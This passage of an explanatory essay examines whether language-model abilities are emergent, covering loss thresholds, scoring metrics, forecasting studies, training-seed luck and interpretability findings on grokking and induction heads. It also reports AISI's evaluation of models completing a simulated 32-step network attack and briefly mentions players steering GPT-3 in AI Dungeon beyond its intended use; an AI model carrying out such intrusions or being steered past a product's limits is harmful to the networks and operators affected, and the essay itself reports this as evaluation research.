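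On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, which included trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. The other four were MMLU; C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three larger models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

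Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option, and it began to rise at the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, which for $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\,(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij})^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues deny that the models had got any better at the task. On questions with four options, where each letter is right equally often, a model that is always certain of option A has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts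 as progress.

Du and colleagues make the same criticism of the LaMDA experiment. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, which was two, two, four and five in the four tasks. If so, a model that spreads its probability evenly would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. The smooth curves may therefore show models becoming less overconfident, with knowledge of the answers appearing only in the largest. This would seriously weaken the evidence from LaMDA, but it relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the scores.

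Du and colleagues found a threshold rather than a jump, since scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly dispute the idea that abilities appear sharply, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. The continuous scores cover only two of the four sets. On GSM8K, a model has to get through several steps and gets credit only for the right final answer, so multiplying the chances of getting each step right could still explain the flat start. But all-or-nothing scoring doesn't always hide early progress, because all 12 sets originally used it and results on eight of them improved smoothly from the beginning.

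Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This is compatible with the older definition. For a fixed amount of training text, they assume that the loss depends on size as

$$\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $\ell_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and $N_0$ and $a$ are positive constants. A threshold $\eta$ in the loss then corresponds to a threshold in size:

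$$N = N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/a}$$

The value of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the training text and on the vocabulary used to split it into tokens. Developers who use other text can't use this value to infer their own model's abilities from its loss.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. It reports that models trained to add fall into two groups when they have to add longer numbers, one much better than the other. To make sure that exact match had not created the two groups, the researchers scored each model by the loss on its worst token. If no token's loss changes by more than 0.1, this score can't change by more than 0.1 either, so it can't turn a small difference into a large one. The models still fell into two groups. Some differences in ability are therefore abrupt even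 without a cutoff, although these are differences between training runs, not between model sizes.

### When only a complete answer counts

Jason Wei has defended the original reports on other grounds. According to Quanta Magazine, his view is that only the right answer matters for an ability such as arithmetic. If someone transfers money and gets one digit of the account number wrong, the money doesn't reach the intended account. If users need complete answers, a model that goes from getting 8% of them right to 80% has become useful quite suddenly, even if its accuracy on each digit improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people want. Their argument is about what causes such a jump, and it doesn't give users a reason to ignore the jump.

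The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

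If all the steps are equally difficult and independent, these results correspond to success rates per step of

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 96.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 98.4\%$$

An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then double the number of complete attacks. But ten attempts is a small sample, and the two versions might not differ at all. A model with a long-run success rate of 45% would succeed in 3 or fewer of 10 attempts about a quarter of the time, and in 6 or more about as often.

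AISI's figures for partial progress can be used to check the assumption that a model is equally likely to succeed at each step. If a model succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time and its first failure ends the attempt, it should complete 18 steps on average. AISI found an average of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16. By the same reasoning, it should have finished the whole attack in about 22% of its attempts, but it never did. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with the assumption, but this is a weak test of it.

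The results would also fit a different explanation, in which 31 of the steps always succeed and one difficult step succeeds 30% of the time for the first version and 60% for the second. The totals would be the same, but the model would have become twice as good at that one step. The first version's seven failed attempts got through about 18 steps on average, so the difficult step would have to be at roughly that point.

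Real attempts are more complicated than either explanation. AISI arranges the steps so that later ones depend on earlier ones. The models also kept making progress when AISI let them produce more text, which suggests that they can often recover from a failed step. The simulated network has no defenders who might notice a mistake and block the attacker. Partial progress also matters to a company under attack, because an intruder who gets halfway can already do damage.

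### Why a steep score can be aggregative

Neither Schaeffer's group nor Wimsatt considers whether a jump of this kind is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, but his four conditions give a clear answer: if the parts of an answer are independent, it is not. The parts are the digits, and the relevant property of each is its chance of being right. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L$$

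If the chances of getting three digits right are 90%, 80% and 50%, the chance of getting the whole answer right is 36% whatever their order, so the rearrangement condition holds. A fourth digit with a chance of 90% would lower the result to 32%, which is a change only in amount. Combining the first two digits first gives the same result as starting with the last two. Because the digits are independent, getting one right neither helps nor hinders the others. Their losses add up in the same way as the decibel gains of amplifiers in series. The losses of the three digits are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, which sum to 1.02, the loss of the whole answer.

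How steeply the score rises has no bearing on whether it is aggregative. In a task of 1,000 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task from 0.004% to 37%. That jump is far more dramatic than GPT-3's in addition, but the score is still aggregative because it is a product of independent chances.

Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This fairly describes an answer whose digits are each right or wrong independently. But it does not follow for the model itself, because rescoring the answers does not show whether the chance of getting a digit right depends on how the model's parameters are organized.

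The conclusion also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote is false. A calculator that adds every column correctly but never carries a 1 would, on random three-digit problems, always get the last digit right, the tens digit right 55% of the time, and the hundreds digit right 50.5% of the time. Multiplying these gives 27.8%, but the calculator would get all three right 30.3% of the time, because problems that need one carry are slightly more likely to need another. The chances of getting each digit right therefore don't determine the chance of getting the whole answer right. Strictly speaking, the interaction condition fails, and the score is emergent relative to the digits.

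The formula $p^L$ is therefore one of the approximations that Wimsatt warns can make a system look more aggregative than it is. It is off by only 2.5 points for this calculator, which may not matter for many purposes, but it was off by about 60 points for the largest GPT-3 model's five-digit sums.

Partial credit can even make an aggregative score emergent. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, with success rates of 50% and 90%, and ends at the first failure. The chance of completing both is 45% in either order, but the average number of completed steps is 0.95 if the harder step comes first and 1.35 if it comes last. The average rises more gently as a model improves, but unlike the all-or-nothing score, it fails the rearrangement condition because it depends on the order of the steps.

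## Whether sudden gains can be predicted

Developers can prepare for a sudden gain in ability if they can predict it, whatever causes it. People who call such gains unpredictable may mean any of three things:

- Nobody did predict the gain.
- Nobody could have predicted it from smaller models with the methods known at the time.
- Nobody could predict it even in principle, however much they knew and however well they could calculate.

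Only the last claim resembles Broad's notion of emergence, and evidence for the other two barely supports it. For example, if nobody predicted GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, people may simply not have tried to.

The claim that sudden gains cannot be predicted even in principle is very hard to defend for any ability a test can score. Training is a long calculation, so someone who had the training program, the text, the random numbers and the details of how the hardware rounds could work out every parameter of the finished model, and then its answer to any question. Broad's archangel could do this easily. People can do it only by carrying out the training, so some abilities may be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Researchers who forecast from smaller models are looking for an approximate shortcut.

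### A smooth average of irregular abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an early account of the problem, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found it paradoxical that a model's overall loss is so predictable when its particular abilities are not. Developers can calculate in advance how much a given investment will reduce the loss, which makes the investment less risky, but they can't tell which abilities the model will gain. For example, Google trained models of different sizes to write computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem barely rose as model size increased a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled to 138 billion.

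The average score can rise predictably even when each skill appears suddenly. Suppose 600 skills each appear at their own model size, and these sizes are spread evenly over six tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase then adds 100 skills, so the average score rises by the same amount each time. A developer can predict that the next tenfold increase will add about 100 skills, but can't tell from the average which ones.

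Some abilities also go unpredicted because nobody thinks to test for them, and no forecasting method helps with these. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that made it generate text on any topic.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, investigated how many abilities do follow a regular curve. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and looked for scores $y$ that fit

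$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ measures the model's error on text held back from training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate.

Lourie and colleagues sorted existing results by the shape of their curves, and the 39% figure is a share of those curves. They did not count how often forecasts from small models were wrong. A curve that fits well can still bend beyond the largest model tested, and a noisy one may become regular if researchers add more questions.

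The shape also depends on how researchers run the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but its models were too similar in loss to show one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law directly relates training computation to benchmark accuracy. Lourie and colleagues accept that regular curves often exist, so this result is compatible with the 39% figure if the law holds only for some tasks and training methods.

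Even the smooth curve for loss can disappear if researchers try too few training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of the settings that engineers choose before training. When they used the best of only 4 or 16 combinations, they saw no reliable scaling law. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

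Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A researcher who tried only 16 combinations might have wrongly concluded that small models can't be used to predict the loss of larger ones. But even with well-chosen settings, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

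### Forecasts made before an ability appears

Forecasting is hardest when every available model still scores at chance, because there is no rising curve to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than models that only see a few examples in a prompt, so weaker models can already show some ability. With more fine-tuning examples, the ability appears even earlier.

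Their method has four steps:

1. Save copies of a small model at different points in its training, and fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples $D$, find the loss $E$ at which scores start to rise. The researchers assume that scores are flat until then and rise in a straight line afterwards, so a model with loss $\ell$ scores $A\max(E-\ell,\,0)+B$.
3. Fit a curve that shows how this threshold moves as the number of examples changes:

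$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the predicted threshold for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters that had little or no success on the tests, then checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the best copies of the small model to see how early they could have made the forecast. For MMLU, they could predict a threshold that took 4.3 times as much training computation to reach as the best model they used had received. The multiple was 3.9 for the math problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

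GPT-3 scored near chance on three-digit addition with 6.7 billion parameters and clearly above chance with 13 billion, which took about twice as much computation to train. A method with a fourfold range might have let OpenAI predict this rise. It would not have predicted the largest model's score of 80%, because that model took 26 times as much computation as the one with 6.7 billion parameters, and because the method predicts only where the rise begins.

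The method may be somewhat worse than the four tests suggest. Snell and colleagues already had the larger models' results and compared several versions of their equation on the same four tests. One of the earlier forecasts for GSM8K also failed, although forecasts from both weaker and stronger models succeeded.

They made one real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training such a model. The example also shows that an error of 0.1 in the loss can be large, because at that size it corresponds to a factor of about three in the number of parameters. The predicted threshold was only about 0.15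 below the loss of the largest model, yet reaching it would take nearly five times as many parameters.

OpenAI has predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, as Snell and colleagues point out, but the smaller models already had those abilities to some degree. Forecasters can predict much further ahead once scores have begun to rise.

Another approach is to look for signs of progress that the test score misses. A student who can't solve a problem may still recognize the right next step in someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models solutions written by experts, most often stronger AI models, and recorded the probabilities the tested models assigned to each next token. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate 80 measures, such as how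 often the expert's token was among the model's top choices.

A combination of these measures ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning tests much better than loss on ordinary text did. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. Early in a model's training, the researchers could also predict its scores after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of other methods. The remaining error may still be large, but the result shows that useful measurements are possible even while a test score is flat.

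### How much depends on luck

Training begins with random parameters and presents the text in random order. Programmers control both with a number called a seed, so they can train models that differ only in their seed. Researchers rarely do this for large models because each run is expensive, and a plot of scores against size usually shows one run per size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes what such plots can miss. Its researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. These are the models whose results fell into two groups even with a continuous score. The most common result jumped from the low group to the high one at a certain size, but the share of successful runs, defined as those that got more than 20% of the answers right, mostly rose gradually. The clear exception was at three layers, where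 successful runs appeared abruptly, since no model with fewer layers could do the task reliably.

Suppose a model either has an ability or lacks it, and its chance of learning the ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, with the ability absent below some size and present from that size up. The jump could come at any size from the second to the fifth. The ability has a 34% chance of appearing, going missing at a larger size and then returning. The developer could easily mistake either pattern for an effect of size, although the chance of learning the ability rises by the same amount at each step.

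The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer with one of the four options. The rest of the network started out the same all 80 times, so the experiment can't show how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

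*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares complete training runs for ten versions of each of five models in the public Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to recognize that a sequence of digits was repeating and continue it correctly. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten versions did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Each task consisted of a single example, so it measures an ability very narrowly.

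If luck matters this much, a forecast for a given model size should be a probability, such as a 30% chance that the model will have the ability. A developer about to train one very large model still wants to know what will happen in that run. Monitoring the model during training can reduce the uncertainty.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. A component that looks back at the previous token always became active before this. Howe predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after that activation, which narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on two new sets of ten models. It was correct for all ten models in the first set and nine in the second.

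The rule had two weaknesses. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for something else, the signal also appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the ability. Requiring a second sign of progress at the same time removed these false alarms. The delay also more than doubled when Howe halved the size of each training adjustment. A rule based on proportions worked better:

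$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{signal}}$$

If the signal comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950. That warning is useful, but it comes about five sixths of the way through the wait.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a similar forecast with a median error of 5% on six models not used to fit the rule. Both papers are single-author preprints. Both forecasts also require knowing in advance which component to watch, and nobody knows this for most abilities.

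### A composite index and a single test

The public mostly sees new products rather than one family of models at several sizes, and products improve for reasons besides scale. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from thousands of models and estimated, for each amount of training computation, a ceiling that 98% of models score below. On four of six tests, the ceiling from one period still fitted the next period's models, with the share below it staying within two percentage points of 98%. On difficult math problems, newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling at the same amount of pre-training computation. The researchers tested the ceilings only within the range of computation that the older models covered, so the results don't show how well the ceilings predict the scores of larger models.

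Products can also improve steadily overall while scores on one test rise sharply. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score on its ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, rose from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) when the test came out in March 2026 to 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) in July and 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) on 3 September.

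Epoch's method allows for this difference. It assumes that a model with capability $C$ gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and steepness $a$:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

If $C$ rises steadily, $s$ stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. Converting the score to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ turns this curve into a straight line. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, rising by roughly one a month both before and after July. Extending the line in July would have given a predicted score of about 60% to 65% for early September. This wasn't possible in March, because a line needs at least two scores and the only one available was 0.5%.

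Three points are very little evidence, however, and it is easy to find a straight line after the fact. The models also come from two companies and differ in much more than size. Even the software that connects a model to the test can change the score. The model that scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs. So we can't tell from the rise whether scale alone produces sudden gains, or whether anyone could have predicted them from smaller models.

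### Whether unpredictability belongs in the definition

Unpredictability in the first two senses depends on the forecaster as well as the model. If a definition of emergence required such unpredictability, beating chance on MMLU might have counted as emergent only until someone tried fine-tuning smaller models, even though the larger models had not changed. The same ability could also be emergent for a laboratory that tries 16 combinations of settings but not for one that tries 256. Broad invented the archangel to keep his definition from depending on the forecaster in this way.

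Luck in training is partly a fact about the world, and not only about what forecasters know. If half of all seeds lead to an ability, that share is a property of the training method. But the same seed gives the same result, apart from differences in rounding, so the ability is still predictable in principle. The share of successful seeds also doesn't explain how a successful model's parts work together.

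Calling a gain unpredictable is more informative when the claim describes a specific forecast, including its method, how far ahead it extends and how large an error it allows. For example, researchers can test the claim that a gain is "unpredictable by fine-tuning models trained with a tenth of the computation", and that claim may stop being true next year without changing the definition of "emergent".

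Wimsatt's definition does not require unpredictability, since the oscillator's frequency is predictable and still emergent in his sense. A property can also be unpredictable without being emergent. If the company that sells lists of facts kept its next list secret, nobody outside the company could predict how the list would score on addition, but the score would still be aggregative.

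## What interpretability research shows about how abilities arise inside a network

Engineers can test what a network can do and read every number inside it without knowing how it does it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this work as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

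The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organized. If an ability has such a mechanism, the parts and their interactions explain it. The ability presumably also depends on how the parts are organized, which would make it emergent in Wimsatt's sense. Researchers can check for such a mechanism in networks small enough to take apart. They look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

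### Memorizing first and generalizing later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of modular sums and similar operations. Modular sums wrap around like hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 70 plus 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't indicate that 7 comes after 6. Each network was trained on the answers in one part of a table and had to fill in the rest.

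Their most dramatic example was division on a clock with 97 hours. They trained the network on half of the table, and it answered that half almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 training steps. It did very poorly on the other half until step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking". They had picked training settings that emphasized how late it can happen.

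The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a task about reordering five objects, when networks saw between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point less made training take 40% to 50% longer. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the training time by between five and eight. For one complicated formula, networks stored the answers and never generalized, even after seeing 95% of the table.

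These jumps happen within a single network whose size never changes, so they are not emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them. They are useful here because the networks are small enough for researchers to find out what changed.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a single-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 (arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours). The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered these perfectly, and began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

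The network turns numbers into angles. It uses five "key frequencies", which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number means turning by 14/113 of a full circle. For 70 plus 60, the computation at this frequency goes as follows:

1. The network represents 70 by an angle of 242° and 60 by an angle of 156°, after leaving out full turns. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
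2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the sum of the angles, using rules from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

3. The sum is 398°, which is the same direction as 38°. The network compares this with the angle for each possible answer, and gives the answer a higher score the closer the two are. The angle for 17 is exactly 38°.

It does the same at the other four frequencies and adds up the results. The score of a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ is therefore roughly

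$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the key frequencies and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each.

One frequency alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With only frequency 14, at a weight of 1, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. With all five frequencies at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4, because frequencies 35 and 52 give the wrong answer negative scores.

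An account like this could describe the network's answers correctly and still be wrong about how it gets them. A table of all 12,769 sums would also match the finished network's answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore calls an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own.

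To test the intermediate steps, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas based on the key frequencies, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the network's scores raised the loss a lot, while removing other frequencies did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the directions through which the neurons pass on these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

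This is a reductive explanation of an ability that appeared suddenly. The evidence for it is causal, since the researchers changed the parts and observed the effects that the algorithm implies.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured the loss when the network's scores contain only the key frequencies. This loss falls as the rotation circuit improves. They also measured the loss on the training sums after removing those frequencies from the scores. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for sums it had memorized.

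| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen sums | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was building the circuit while its results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost the answers it had memorized. It lost them because of weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Parameters shrink toward zero unless they keep reducing the loss. The rotation circuit handles all the sums with smaller parameters than memorization does, so the memorized answers gradually disappear.

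A simplified example shows how the result can still be sudden. Suppose that for some unseen sum, the rotation circuit adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, while leftovers from memorization add 6 points to a wrong one. If no other answers matter, the right answer has a probability of 12%. Once weight decay has reduced the 6 points to 3, that probability is 73%. The network's top answer switches from wrong to right when the leftovers fall below 4 points, even though nothing inside the network has changed suddenly.

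Unlike the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found by rescoring answers, these measures also show what is improving. But they do not predict when the jump will come, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating them also requires the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, and delayed generalization is still the setting where they have done this most completely.

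A good theory of the competition between memorizing and generalizing can nevertheless make predictions. Memorizing more sums takes larger parameters, but the rotation circuit needs parameters of about the same size however many sums there are. Below a critical amount of data, memorizing should therefore take smaller parameters than the circuit. Vikrant Varma and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that a network that had already generalized should go back to memorizing if its training continued on few enough examples, and that a network should generalize only partly when trained on close to the critical amount. The survey reports that they confirmed both predictions.

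The ability can arise without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) deliberately produced the delay in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, results on seen and unseen sums improve at the same time.

There is also some evidence of delayed generalization in large language models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, who found that a large language model began to generalize at different times in different subjects, often well after its training loss had levelled off. Meanwhile, the paths that different examples took through the model became less random and more alike. This suggests that the model reorganized internally, but it is far from identifying an algorithm that the model uses.

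### Two heads that continue a pattern

Modular addition is an artificial task, but researchers have also found a circuit that real language models use all the time. It consists of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best.

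Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A has just come up again, the pair makes B more likely to be the next token. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" occurs early in a story and the latest word is "Mrs". Treating each word as one token, the circuit works like this:

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, adds to each token's list a record of the token before it. The list for "Dursley" now includes the information that "Mrs" came just before.
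2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, looks from the new "Mrs" for any earlier token that came just after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit also works on sequences of random tokens, so it does more than store common phrases. It can make some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models become worse at predicting "Potter" there once they have induction heads.

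Without the previous-token head, nothing marks "Dursley" as the word after "Mrs". The induction head could at best find the earlier "Mrs" itself, and copying that would be no help. Without the induction head, the record is still there, but no component uses it to find "Dursley". Suppose the complete circuit raises the chance of a correct continuation from 5% to 85%. Removing either head then costs 80 percentage points. The two losses add up to 160 points, twice what the pair contributes, so we can't divide the credit between the heads by removing them one at a time. (GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, seems to have a second way of doing this, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the later head looks one place further along.)

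Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in units of loss after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. An advantage of 0.4 means that the right token gets, on average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

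Models with one layer never made this improvement, as we would expect if it depends on one head using another's output. The researchers then changed the design so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the original key of token $j$, and training sets the share $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. This replaces the previous-token head without needing a separate layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. So the improvement depends on the connection between a token and its predecessor, however the network makes it.

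Krakauer and colleagues would not accept the abruptness of this improvement as evidence of emergence, because a program may work only once its last piece is in place, and the resulting jump in performance is not emergent. The jump doesn't matter under Wimsatt's definition either, but an ability that needs two cooperating heads is emergent because it depends on their cooperation, even if both heads develop slowly.

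The growth of an induction head can also have a simple description. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified task and a modified transformer. They proved that training moves the parameters in only 19 independent directions, and in their experiments 3 of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time required grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length takes about four times as much training. This resembles a successful coarse-graining because, at least in that simplified setting, three variables are enough to describe how the head forms without tracking every parameter.

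Olsson and colleagues' evidence is weaker for large models. They removed heads only from small models, and had as few as 15 snapshots of training for large ones. Something else that forms at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, might have caused part of the improvement.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from somewhat larger models. Its researchers removed all the induction heads from three language models and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so other components must have helped it. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

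### Testing the four conditions

A network can be divided into neurons, heads, layers or even frequencies, and Wimsatt's conditions may give different answers for each. Before testing them, we have to decide what counts as rearranging the parts. Consider two neurons that both receive a number $x$ and together produce the output

$$y = 2\max(0,\,x-1) + 5\max(0,\,x-2)$$

If $x$ is 4, the output is $2\times3+5\times2=16$. Writing the second neuron first, along with its factor of 5, still gives 16. But if the neurons swap only their outgoing connections, so that the first is multiplied by 5 and the second by 2, the output is 19.

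Moving a neuron together with all its connections changes its place in a list of neurons but not how it is connected, just as moving a capacitor to the other end of a workbench with its wires still attached leaves the circuit unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons can be listed in more than $10^{1000}$ orders, and all of them describe the same network. If this kind of reordering counted as meeting the rearrangement condition, the oscillator circuit would meet it too.

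In the network that adds by rotation, a real rearrangement can change the operation. Suppose someone exchanges the cosine and sine of the second number before the network combines them with those of the first. Instead of $\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$, the network gets

$$\cos x\sin y-\sin x\cos y=\sin(y-x)$$

The same four values now describe the difference between the two angles instead of their sum. The interaction condition also fails, because each value's effect depends on what the network multiplies it by.

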